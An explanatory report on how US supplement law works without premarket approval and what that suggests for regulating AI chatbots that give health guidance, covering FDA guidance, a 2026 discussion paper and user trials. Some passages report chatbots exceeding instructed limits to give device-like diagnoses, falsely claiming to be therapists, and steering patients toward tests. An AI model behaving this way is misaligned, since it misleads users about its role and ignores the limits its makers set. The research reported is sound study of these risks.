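# Regulating health products after sale: what supplement rules offer for AI health guidance

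## How can a health product be sold without prior approval?

A dietary supplement is a product that people swallow to add a vitamin, mineral, herb, amino acid or similar ingredient to their diet. In the United States, supplements are sold without premarket approval, which is a regulator's decision that a product is safe and effective enough to go on the market. The country relies on post-market regulation, meaning everything a regulator does about a product once people can buy it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency for food and medicines, does most of this work under the *Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994* (DSHEA). General-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now answer health questions, also without premarket approval, so three decades of experience with supplements is relevant to how governments might oversee them.

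### One bottle of tablets

A company that wants to sell calcium tablets labeled "builds strong bones" must register its factory with the FDA before production starts. It must follow good manufacturing practice, rules meant to ensure that the tablets contain what the label lists, at the right strength and purity. The label must call the product a dietary supplement, list every ingredient, give the amount of calcium per serving, and carry a US address or phone number where customers can report serious harm. The company must also have evidence that the bone claim is truthful and not misleading, print a disclaimer beside the claim, and notify the FDA within 30 days of first selling the tablets with it.

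No official has approved the tablets or the label. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Dietary Supplements*, the agency does not test supplements before sale, and no law limits how much of an ingredient a maker may put in one serving. The maker generally does not have to show the agency its safety evidence, before or after the product goes on sale. The FDA has the factory on its register but may not know the tablets exist. Cara Welch of the FDA has said that most products can lawfully reach the market "without FDA even knowing".

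Nobody has an exact count of the supplements on sale. Congress used a figure of about 4,000 products in 1994. FDA officials put the number at 55,000 for 2009, according to *Dietary Supplements* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Recent estimates range from "as many as 100,000", in the American College of Physicians' *ACP says underregulated dietary supplements endanger public health* (2026), to more than 125,000, in *Dietary supplements in integrative oncology* (2026). In 2009 GAO recommended that the FDA seek the power to make supplement firms identify themselves and list their products every year. The College was still calling for product registration in July 2026.

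### Why a drug is different

A company with a new osteoporosis drug, by contrast, cannot sell it until the FDA has approved its label and concluded, from "substantial evidence" gathered in the laboratory and in trials on people, that the drug is safe and works for the use the company has in mind (Congressional Research Service, *Food and Dietary Supplement Labeling Claims*, 2025). Congress adopted this system in October 1962, after the sleeping pill thalidomide had caused malformations in thousands of babies in Western Europe. Companies had been required to show safety since 1938, but the 1962 amendments also made them prove effectiveness and barred sale until the FDA specifically approved the application (Meadows, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*, 2006).

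The law distinguishes the drug from the tablets mostly by purpose, not chemistry. The U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally* defines a drug as an article "intended for use" in diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease, or an article other than food intended to affect the structure or any function of the body. A device is an instrument, machine or similar article that has the same kinds of purpose but does not work mainly through chemical action in the body or by being metabolised. Congress has since exempted some software from the definition of a device. Lawyers call a product's purpose its intended use, and the FDA infers it from such things as the seller's claims. If the calcium maker changed its label to read "treats osteoporosis", the same tablets would become an unapproved drug.

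### The 1994 bargain

DSHEA classes supplements as food, but a supplement can still meet the legal definition of a drug, which is why a disease claim changes its legal status. The act regulates supplement ingredients less strictly than those in ordinary food. A company that adds a new substance to breakfast cereal generally needs the FDA to approve it as a food additive, unless qualified experts already recognise it as safe. DSHEA exempts supplement ingredients from the additive rules, so the firm judges their safety itself.

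That exemption was meant to stop the FDA from arguing, as it had since the late 1970s, that an ingredient became a food additive when a maker put it into a capsule. Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah, the bill's chief sponsor, complained that under this theory the FDA could win with an affidavit from one of its own scientists stating that experts did not generally regard the product as safe (*To Amend the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, Congressional Record, 1994). Two federal appeals courts had rejected the theory in 1993, in cases about black currant oil, and one of them called it an "Alice in Wonderland" approach.

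DSHEA requires the government to prove every element of its case to get an unsafe supplement off the market. It must show that the supplement is adulterated, the legal term for a product too dangerous or too badly made to sell. For an ingredient already in use, that usually means proving "a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury" when people take the product as its label suggests. The judge decides without deferring to the FDA's opinion. Before officials refer such a case to a federal prosecutor for civil proceedings, they must notify the company and give it a chance to respond. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can act faster by declaring an imminent hazard, but cannot delegate that decision and must promptly open a formal proceeding to confirm or withdraw it.

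The government can meet this burden when the evidence is strong enough, as the FDA did in 2004 when it banned the weight-loss herb ephedra. The burden matters most when nobody has studied the product. Unlike a drug, a supplement without trials stays on the market, so its maker has little reason to pay for research that might count against it. *Dietary Supplement Bioactives* (2026) describes circular incentives that leave no party clearly placed to fill the gaps in the evidence.

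American drug law once worked in a similar way. Until 1938, the government had to prove a medicine's label false before it could remove the product. Meadows describes the case of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed that a former shirt salesman promoted for diabetes. The government took him to court and produced the death certificates of diabetics who had used it, but the jury found for the salesman. Prosecutors then also had to prove intent to defraud. DSHEA does not require this, so it is stricter than the old drug law, but it still puts the burden of proof on the government.

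Congress made two exceptions to this hands-off approach. One concerns new dietary ingredients, those not marketed in the United States before 15 October 1994. Unless the ingredient is already in the food supply in a chemically unaltered form, the firm must write to the FDA at least 75 days before sale and explain why it expects the product to be safe. DSHEA does not require the firm to wait for a favourable reply before selling. The exception also changes what the government has to prove. A new ingredient counts as adulterated if there is too little information to give reasonable assurance of its safety, so missing evidence can count against the seller.

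Firms have had to work out much of what such a notice should contain. In 2000, GAO pointed out the lack of guidance. The FDA issued its final guidance on identity and safety information only in October 2026, and further sections are still to come (Daniells 2026, *NDI notifications*). The guidance takes a case-by-case approach and suggests 25 years as a benchmark for a documented history of safe use.

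The other exception is manufacturing. DSHEA let the FDA write production standards for supplements, provided that the agency modelled them on the rules for food and required only tests for which methods were generally available. The standards took full effect in 2010, sixteen years after the Act. They cover whether a capsule contains what its label lists, so a capsule that meets them can still be useless or harmful.

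### The argument for access and the argument from unseen risk

The law grew out of a safety crisis, though it left the FDA with less power than before. For years the agency had mostly left supplements alone unless a product caused harm or carried an open drug claim. That changed after 38 deaths and 1,500 other adverse effects that officials attributed to L-tryptophan, an amino acid sold as a supplement. Margaret Gilhooley, a law professor and former FDA lawyer, describes these events in *Deregulation and the Administrative Role* (2001). An FDA task force concluded that L-tryptophan was an unapproved food additive and, because of how it was marketed, an unapproved drug. It also raised concerns about herbal products. The industry warned people that their vitamins were at risk, and on a national "blackout day" shops draped black crepe over products that customers might lose. Gilhooley thinks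 the task force may have planned to enforce the rules only selectively, and that the FDA might have prevented the legislation by saying more clearly what it did not intend to pursue.

Hatch told the Senate that 100 million Americans used supplements and that the FDA was keeping them from better health. His best example was folic acid, which helps prevent certain birth defects. The Public Health Service recommended in September 1992 that all women of childbearing age get enough of it, yet the FDA did not propose to allow a label claim until October 1993. In the meantime, sellers could not lawfully repeat the government's advice. In the Act's findings, Congress also presented supplements as a way to prevent chronic disease and hold down long-term health spending.

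Senator Edward Kennedy supported access but feared that the bill's definition was too broad. He warned that products other countries treated as prescription drugs would reach Americans with inadequate safeguards, and said the FDA needed to be able to remove dangerous ones quickly. Later negotiations partly addressed his side's concerns. The Senate's August text had required the Secretary to find a "substantial and unreasonable" risk after a formal rulemaking, but the final Act requires a "significant or unreasonable" risk and drops the rulemaking requirement.

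The folic acid episode shows that slow approval can lead to deaths or illness, but the dispute was about what sellers could say about folic acid, which was on sale throughout. On safety, Congress relied on a finding that problems with supplements were "relatively rare". It had little means of knowing whether this was true, because firms had no duty to pass on reports of serious harm until December 2007.

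The two sides' positions have changed very little. In July 2026 the American College of Physicians asked Congress to require premarket approval. According to the trade magazine Nutritional Outlook (2026), its central complaint was that DSHEA relies too heavily on surveillance after sale. The Council for Responsible Nutrition, a trade group, objected to any demand for "drug-like efficacy" before sale, as Stern (2026) reported in *'Not prescription drugs'*. The Natural Products Association (2026), another trade group, replied that approval would restrict access, raise prices and kill innovation. It also listed powers that the FDA already has, including inspections, mandatory recalls, seizures and prosecutions. These powers show that the agency can act, but they are a weaker answer to the physicians' worry that the FDA learns of a danger only after people have taken the product.

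### Who enforces the rules, and with what

The FDA is responsible for safety, quality and labels. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, regulates advertising under a division of labour that the two agencies wrote down in 1971. Their roles overlap, since the FDA also reads advertisements to work out a product's intended use. Courts decide whether the government has proved a supplement adulterated and whether restrictions on claims violate the constitutional protection of commercial speech. States also pass their own laws. *Mid-year 2026* (Sherman, 2026) found that no single event had fundamentally changed the regulatory landscape, but that new state laws and continuing lawsuits were pushing companies to reassess their legal risk.

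Without prior approval, regulators rely mainly on three tools. The first is reports of harm. A firm named on a supplement's label must send the FDA any report it receives of a serious adverse event within 15 business days. A serious adverse event is a death, a hospital stay or something comparably grave that follows use of the product, whether or not the product caused it. Consumers and doctors can also report these events, but they don't have to. The system depends on people noticing that something has gone wrong, suspecting the supplement and telling someone.

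Rules on claims limit what the seller may promise and require evidence for it. They make sense if buyers choose and use a product largely because of what the seller tells them, and if the seller fixes the wording in advance, so that an official can read it on a label. Recalls, which remove or correct goods already sold, work only if the regulator knows which product is at fault and the firm can find it and get it back.

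Like the calcium tablets, an AI assistant that answers a question about chest pain has not been approved beforehand, but it writes a new answer for each user and its provider can change it overnight. Would recalls, reports of harm and rules on claims still work for such a product? Where they would not, could regulators adapt them, or would the product need some form of check before release?

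## Why do AI assistants that give health guidance need no approval?

The legal status of software, like that of the calcium tablets, depends on the purpose for which its maker offers it. If the maker of a chatbot does not offer it for medical use, the chatbot can therefore tell a user what a blood result means, which medicine to try and whether to go to hospital without any official checking the chatbot first.

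### Three products and one test

FDA officials apply the intended-use test in stages. They first determine the product's purpose from its design and the circumstances of its sale as well as the company's claims. If the purpose is medical, they check whether the software fits an exclusion in section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US statute on food and medicines. If no exclusion applies, the agency may still choose not to enforce device rules against a low-risk product, a policy called enforcement discretion. Only software that is still regulated as a device after these steps could need premarket review, and most of the lowest-risk devices are exempt.

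The maker of a general chatbot sells it for drafting letters, writing code and answering questions on any subject. The company knows many customers ask about their health, but it does not advertise the product for that, so in practice the test ends at the first stage. Commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's purview, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. The agency's stated principle on generative AI (GenAI), which produces new text or images, is that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", as quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

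ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, is a harder case. Users can connect their medical records and wellness apps in a separate area of ChatGPT, then ask what a test result means or how to prepare for an appointment. OpenAI presents the feature as a support for medical care and says it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, which counts against classifying it as a device. But because it reads people's medical records and explains their results, it will often be dealing with disease, as a device would. The exclusion for wellness software may cover tips on diet and exercise, but it less easily covers an explanation of an abnormal kidney test. OpenAI offers the feature without FDA authorisation, and its legal position rests largely on its own description of the feature's purpose.

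An app sold with the promise that it will tell users whether they have diabetes is a device, because diagnosing disease is a purpose named in the legal definition and no exclusion covers the app. Calling it "informational" in small print would not change that. The company would normally have to show the FDA that the app is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market or, if nothing comparable exists, ask the agency to classify it as a new type of device.

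The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI component, but none of them uses generative AI, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, does count UpDoc, a tool for following up patients under a clinician's supervision, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. But Innolitics also describes UpDoc as a conversational interface that follows a fixed protocol, which may explain why the spokesperson did not count it.

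All three products could run on the same model and give a user the same answer. Only the maker that openly promises a diagnosis has to prove anything before selling its product, so companies have a reason to keep their claims vague. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a partner at the law firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools now on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig".

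### The exclusions for wellness and for clinicians

Congress created the software exclusions in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. One of them removes wellness software from the definition of a device if its function is intended solely to maintain or encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating a disease, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026). A chatbot that plans a week of walks qualifies, but one that plans them to lower a user's high blood pressure is much closer to falling outside the exclusion.

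In 2024, Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors. The feature analyses users' data and gives them personalised wellness recommendations. The company said it did not require a premarket submission.

Another exclusion covers clinical decision support, software that helps health professionals decide what to do. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists four criteria, all of which the software must meet. It must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline. It must support or advise a health care professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

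Tools aimed at patients fail the third criterion because a patient is not a health care professional. They would also have trouble meeting the fourth. A cardiologist who sees a suggested diagnosis and the guideline behind it can notice that the guideline does not fit the case, but most patients can't, however clearly the software shows its sources. Congress let decision support go unregulated because it expected a trained person to catch the errors.

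Software that suggests diagnoses to a hospital's doctors may be exempt by statute, but the exemption does not cover software that offers the same suggestions to patients as a diagnostic aid. General assistants do not need the exemption because their makers do not claim a medical purpose.

### What changed on 6 January 2026

The FDA reissued its guidance on wellness products and clinical decision support on 6 January 2026. Guidance describes how the agency reads the law and what it plans to enforce, but does not bind companies. Marty Makary, then FDA Commissioner, said the clinical decision support guidance would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

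The main change for clinicians' software is that the FDA now says it will use enforcement discretion when a program gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other criterion. Under the 2022 version, a program that gave a doctor one specific recommendation, rather than a list of options, was a device. The new version drops that statement but still places a specific diagnostic or treatment directive outside the exclusion. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls this perhaps the most substantive change and "also a bit confusing".

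The wellness guidance now covers more wearables. The FDA will treat estimates of blood pressure, oxygen saturation, blood glucose and heart rate variability as wellness outputs if the device is non-invasive, low-risk and intended solely for wellness, according to McGuireWoods' *Signaling More Flexibility, FDA Says More Wearable Devices Qualify for General Wellness*. An assistant that comments on such readings may now qualify more easily as a wellness product.

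The changes in the two documents matter less for patients' chatbots than the reaction to them suggested. The FDA cannot extend the clinicians' exclusion to patients by guidance, because the statute limits it to professionals, and general chatbots were already outside the device rules. Some in the industry took the documents as deregulation, but Covington's lawyers did not see a fundamental shift in the clinical guidance, and Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* found more flexibility in certain areas but no wholesale revision.

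### Can a chatbot keep to its stated purpose?

The intended-use test works best when a maker can decide what a product does and limit it to that. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* reports a test by Gary Weissman and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania of whether instructions can limit a language model in this way. They gave GPT-4 and Llama 3, both leading models in 2024, the FDA's criteria for unregulated decision support and told them to stay within those criteria. Both models still gave the kind of specific diagnosis or treatment advice that the FDA associates with a device, especially in emergencies.

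The result weakens the assumption that a maker can keep a general model out of medicine through instructions. The models tested are long out of date, though, and newer ones may follow such instructions better or worse. The result does not make either chatbot a device in law, because the legal definition depends on the maker's purpose and not on the output alone.

People also use chatbots for purposes their makers did not advertise. At a meeting of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee in November 2025, experts worried about people turning to unregulated chatbots for mental health support. William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told the committee that nearly a quarter of language model users in one study had used a model for mental health, and that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. The meeting was about digital mental health devices,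 but much of the worry concerned products that the FDA does not treat as devices.

### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA's device centre published a 30-page discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, with 26 questions for the public. The paper has no legal force. The agency's page on it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says that it is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy and sets no expectations for evidence in future applications. The FDA also declined to address whether it already has the legal authority to do what the paper describes.

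Many companies had expected the FDA to issue draft guidance rather than a discussion paper. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy may be months or years away. For earlier kinds of AI device, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance years later.

The paper applies only to software that is already a device. The FDA did not say in it which software qualifies, which was the most important question for the maker of a general assistant. The agency acknowledged that companies are using generative AI for many functions in health care, "some or all of which" may fall outside its device oversight.

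**The risk grid.** For software that does count as a device, the FDA suggests judging risk on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts. *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) lists four levels: giving information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack or stroke; giving information that directs action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care; acting under a professional's supervision; and acting on its own. The second axis is how badly someone could be hurt by relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

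Risk depends on both the medical decision involved and whether the software gives advice or acts for itself. Software that only gives advice carries little risk when it suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash, but a lot when it advises whether chest pain needs a trip to the emergency department or how to adjust a dose of long-acting insulin. Among programs that act for themselves, one that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat is less risky than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

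An assistant that explains a routine cholesterol result, so that the user can discuss it at next month's appointment, belongs near the bottom corner of the grid. It doesn't tell the user what to do, and a doctor will see the same result before anyone acts on it. An assistant that tells a person with diabetes how much insulin to inject tonight also only gives information, but it belongs high on the consequences axis because a wrong dose can kill and the information directs what the person does.

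A conversation with an AI assistant can begin with general health information and drift into instructions. For example, a user who asks about cholesterol may go on to ask whether to stop taking a statin. The FDA therefore proposes to assess such products over realistic conversations, not single replies. It regards directiveness as a matter of degree. An answer can become more directive by being more specific or personal, even if it avoids words like "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026).

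The agency is also considering whether to rate patient-facing software as riskier, since patients are less able to spot a mistake. It would count sending either too few or too many people to hospital as an error. Sending too few delays care they need, while sending everybody causes anxiety and unnecessary treatment, and users may stop trusting the assistant.

Nobody can test an AI assistant on every question a user might type. The FDA borrows its approach from medical training, where examiners test a sample of a doctor's knowledge and supervisors then watch the doctor at work. The software would first go through benchmarking, a large set of tests outside the clinic. The FDA lists ten elements, and a maker would choose the ones relevant to its product. They include recognising an emergency, staying within scope when a user pushes for more, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses, and performing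 equally well for people with different dialects or levels of literacy. Refusing too often would also count as a failure.

The maker would then confirm the results under clinical conditions. Less demanding methods include running the software on past patients' questions, or in "shadow" mode, where it answers live cases but nobody acts on the answers. The maker could also have actors play patients, or have clinicians judge the software's answers to real cases. The most demanding method is a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial, though the FDA does not expect one for every product. In each case the maker would test the finished product as people will use it, not just the underlying model.

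Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks these proposals largely amount to the verification and validation that device makers already do. Lenz objects that the FDA skipped an earlier problem, which is how to define what software is supposed to do when its outputs vary. A maker needs that definition before anyone can set a pass mark, and the more general the assistant, the harder the definition is to write.

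The FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if its maker monitors it more closely once people are using it. The maker could repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and check whether performance worsens as the users or the underlying model change. Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes certain future updates and the FDA agrees to them in advance, which could let the maker release those updates without a new application for each. But makers may find it hard to describe in advance how a generative model will change.

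Innolitics favours the exchange, arguing that a study before sale measures one version of a model on one group of people, months before launch, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. This is a good argument for monitoring but a weaker one for doing less beforehand, because monitoring finds a dangerous answer only after somebody has received it. The exchange would also save Innolitics' clients money. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered device makers a similar exchange before, in guidance on weighing benefits and risks, but has been reluctant to follow through. Lenz also thinks the monitoring proposals may need new legal powers.

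Congress made a much bigger exchange of this kind in 1994, when it gave up nearly all evidence on supplements before sale. The FDA would not go that far with generative AI devices, because it would still decide whether each one could be sold. It has gone further in a small pilot called TEMPO, which exempts participating companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent.

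Many device makers build on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company has trained. They may know little about how it was made, and its developer may update it without warning. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily send it a confidential "master file" with details such as training data, known failures, health benchmark results, safeguards and commitments to announce updates. Device makers could then refer to the file in their own applications without seeing its contents. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to a gel capsule maker showing the FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug companies that buy the capsules.

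Submitting a master file would not get the model approved for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective. The FDA notes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A company whose chatbot already answers health questions without being a device seems to have no incentive beyond selling the model to device makers.

### The comments

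The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments. Reuter (2026) reported on 3 November, in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, that they came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

ATA Action, the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, backed the two-axis grid but wanted the FDA to regulate products by their clinical function and risk, not by whether they use generative AI. It also asked the agency to compare AI with the care patients would actually get without it. It argued that patients in rural and poor areas often wait months for care or get none (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

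The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, was warier of the grid. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it asked the FDA to decide whether a function is a device at all before placing it on the grid, and to publish objective criteria with worked examples. Without them, two makers might classify similar products differently. The Chamber feared that sharp lines between categories would lead companies to design products with the boundaries in mind rather than the risks. It also opposed any presumption that software is riskier because a patient uses it. It said a tool that gathers points for a future appointment differs from one that recommends changing a medicine immediately. The example is fair, but it doesn't account for patients who cancel the appointment after reading the points.

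Provider groups urged the FDA to hold developers, not doctors, responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation.

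People outside the industry wanted the FDA to consider more than devices. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that commercial chatbots are among the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wanted more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

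### Does the FDA lack the power, or choose not to use it?

Some lawyers argue that the FDA could regulate many of these assistants now and has decided not to. Their best evidence is the agency's regulation on intended use, which allows officials to infer a product's purpose from the circumstances of its sale, including the seller's knowledge that people use it for something the seller neither labels nor advertises it for. An AI company provides considerable evidence of such a purpose when it publishes figures on how many people ask its chatbot about their health, trains the model to answer them well and builds a special area for medical records. Crowell & Moring read the discussion paper as a warning along these lines. It advised companies that had concluded their tools were outside FDA jurisdiction to reconsider, especially for patient-facing products that they describe as educational.

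The argument is stronger for a health feature than for a general chatbot. If a company's knowledge that people seek medical advice from its product were enough to make it a device, search engines and home medical encyclopaedias might be devices too, a result courts are unlikely to welcome. A feature built around medical records is different because its maker designed it for health. Abinader's proposal to oversee chatbots however companies market them would probably need Congress to change the law, since the law defines a device by its purpose.

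Opponents of device rules also object that a company facing months of testing and review might make its chatbot refuse health questions, and people with no doctor to ask would lose a source of help. ATA Action made its point about real alternatives in defence of AI devices, but it applies more strongly to a chatbot that people already use at home. How much people would lose depends on how often the answers are right and what they do with them. The FDA could also regulate one high-risk function, such as insulin dosing, and leave the rest of an assistant alone. That would reduce the loss, provided that the company could keep that function separate from the chatbot's other functions.

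### The same gap in Europe

European law also starts with a product's purpose, and it gives the manufacturer even more say in defining that purpose. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 defines intended purpose by what the manufacturer states in its labels, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. Its preamble says general-purpose software is not a medical device, even when people use it in health care, and neither is software for lifestyle and well-being. A company that sells a general assistant and avoids medical claims can therefore stay outside the regulation, much as it can in the United States.

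The EU's highest court had already taken this approach to hardware. In 2012 it ruled on a system for recording the brain's electrical activity, which BioSemi sold for research and not for medical use. A competitor, Brain Products, wanted sales stopped because the system was not certified as a medical device. The court held that a product that investigates a process in the body is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose.

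Europe is stricter than the United States with companies that state a medical purpose. It has no equivalent of the American exclusion for clinicians' software, so a program that helps doctors choose a diagnosis or treatment is generally a medical device and usually needs a certificate from an independent body before sale. A European hospital may therefore have to wait for certified software while its doctors and patients put the same questions to an uncertified general chatbot.

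## What is known about the benefits and harms of AI health guidance?

In the past year, 32% of American adults used an AI chatbot for health information, according to *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, a poll that the health policy research group KFF published in March 2026. The same share use social media for this. OpenAI reports that about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week. Researchers know far less about what happens to these people afterwards. They have tested many chatbots on invented cases and run a few trials with members of the public, but nobody has a count of the injuries.

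### Who asks, and why

In the KFF poll, 65% of those who used AI for health advice said wanting a quick answer was a major reason, and 36% said they felt more comfortable looking things up in private. Some, especially younger adults, used it because they had trouble paying for care or getting an appointment. People without insurance were more likely than others to ask a chatbot about their mental health.

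Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June. Some chatbot users wanted to work out a diagnosis themselves, and others wanted to understand a lab result or a treatment. Nearly all of them found the information helpful. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found that use increased most among adults aged 45 and over and first-time users.

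About 14 million Americans have skipped seeing a health care provider because of a chatbot's advice, according to survey data from West Health and Gallup quoted in George Washington University's *New Studies Raise Red Flags About Using AI Chatbots for Medical Advice*. Presumably some of them avoided an unnecessary visit and others missed care they needed, but nobody knows the proportions.

### What people gain

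Much of the reliable health information online is written for clinicians, and doctors often use jargon that patients don't like to question. A chatbot can explain the same material in plain words at any hour, and explain it again if the reader still doesn't understand. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) are mainly concerned with harm in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, but they accept that a chatbot may be the only affordable source of medical advice for some people.

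Chatbots can also prompt people to get care. *More than Decision Support* (2026), a study based on patients' diaries, describes a woman who consulted two chatbots. Both told her that her problem was serious and that she needed an immediate ear examination with an otoscope, and she promptly went for one. Another participant used a chatbot to compare three kinds of surgery. These diaries are evidence that chatbots can help patients, but they don't measure how often that happens.

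For many users, the alternative to an AI chatbot is a search engine. According to *When Patients Go to "Dr. Google"* (2025), roughly 35% of people have searched the internet about an acute problem just before seeking emergency care, and up to 75% of the health information from such searches contains inaccuracies. A chatbot that makes mistakes could therefore still be an improvement on a search engine.

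### Do people decide better with a chatbot?

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants read a medical scenario, imagined facing it at home, listed the conditions they suspected, and chose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Those in a control group were told to use whatever they normally would, which for most meant internet search or their own knowledge.

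When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions. The control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

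The transcripts help explain the gap. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. The chatbots suggested about two conditions per conversation, but only a third of these were correct, and users were poor at picking out the right ones. One participant trusted the answer because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

People with real symptoms may describe them more fully than people reading about someone else's. All three models date from 2024, and newer assistants may be better at asking for missing details. Google researchers trained one to do this, and *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reports that 130 users found it more helpful than the model it was built from. But the researchers measured users' opinions of the conversation, and people can like a conversation and still make the wrong decision.

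The trial's findings about testing may remain relevant after the models it studied are replaced. Bean and colleagues compared their results with the same models' scores on medical exam questions. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam while its users scored under 20%. Simulated patients, played by another language model, also did better than real participants, and their results were only weakly related to those of real people. This is a problem for the approach in the FDA's August discussion paper, which starts with benchmarks and reserves studies with patients for some products. A product could pass the early stages without helping its users.

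### What changed when patients asked first

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a second large trial, run with real patients at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025. The researchers randomised 12,498 online bookings, and half of the patients received a link to a chatbot before their appointment. A startup had built the chatbot on a widely used general-purpose model.

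Only 17% of the patients who received the link used it, but the whole group was 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription (from an average of 87%) and 2.7 points more likely to have a diagnostic test (from an average of 23%). The estimated effects on those who used the chatbot were about five times as large.

These changes matched the chatbot's advice. When it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time, compared with 7.8% for antibiotics and 3.8% for traditional Chinese medicine. Patients had rarely asked about tests or medicines, so the chatbot usually brought them up.

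Chen and colleagues call such advice directional and attribute it to legal risk. A developer could be blamed for recommending a medicine that harms someone, but the patient and the health system bear the cost of an unnecessary test. The researchers also sent the patients' opening messages to six other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found the same pattern. Every model recommended tests without caution in at least 92% of mentions, while the figure for medicines ranged from 10% to 56%. The researchers argue that this wide range reflects developers' choices rather than medical evidence. Their explanation of the range seems right, but some caution about medicines is reasonable in an adviser that can't examine the patient.

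It is hard to say whether the patients were better off, and Chen and colleagues don't attempt an overall verdict. Doctors in China are known to overprescribe, so fewer antibiotics may well be a benefit. Total spending did not change, and patients in the chatbot group were slightly less likely to come back within two weeks. They were also less satisfied and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, although only 13% of patients answered that survey. Doctors said that patients who had used AI described their symptoms more clearly. Every patient in the trial had already booked an appointment, so the trial can't show what happens when someone asks a chatbot and then stays at home.

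### How good are the answers?

Most other research evaluates chatbots' answers without studying users. Error rates vary greatly with the questions asked. HealthDay's *chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) describes a February 2025 audit of five popular chatbots, in which two experts rated 49.6% of the answers as problematic and 19.6% as highly problematic. The auditors deliberately chose subjects that attract misinformation, such as stem cells and cancer, so the rate for everyday questions is probably lower.

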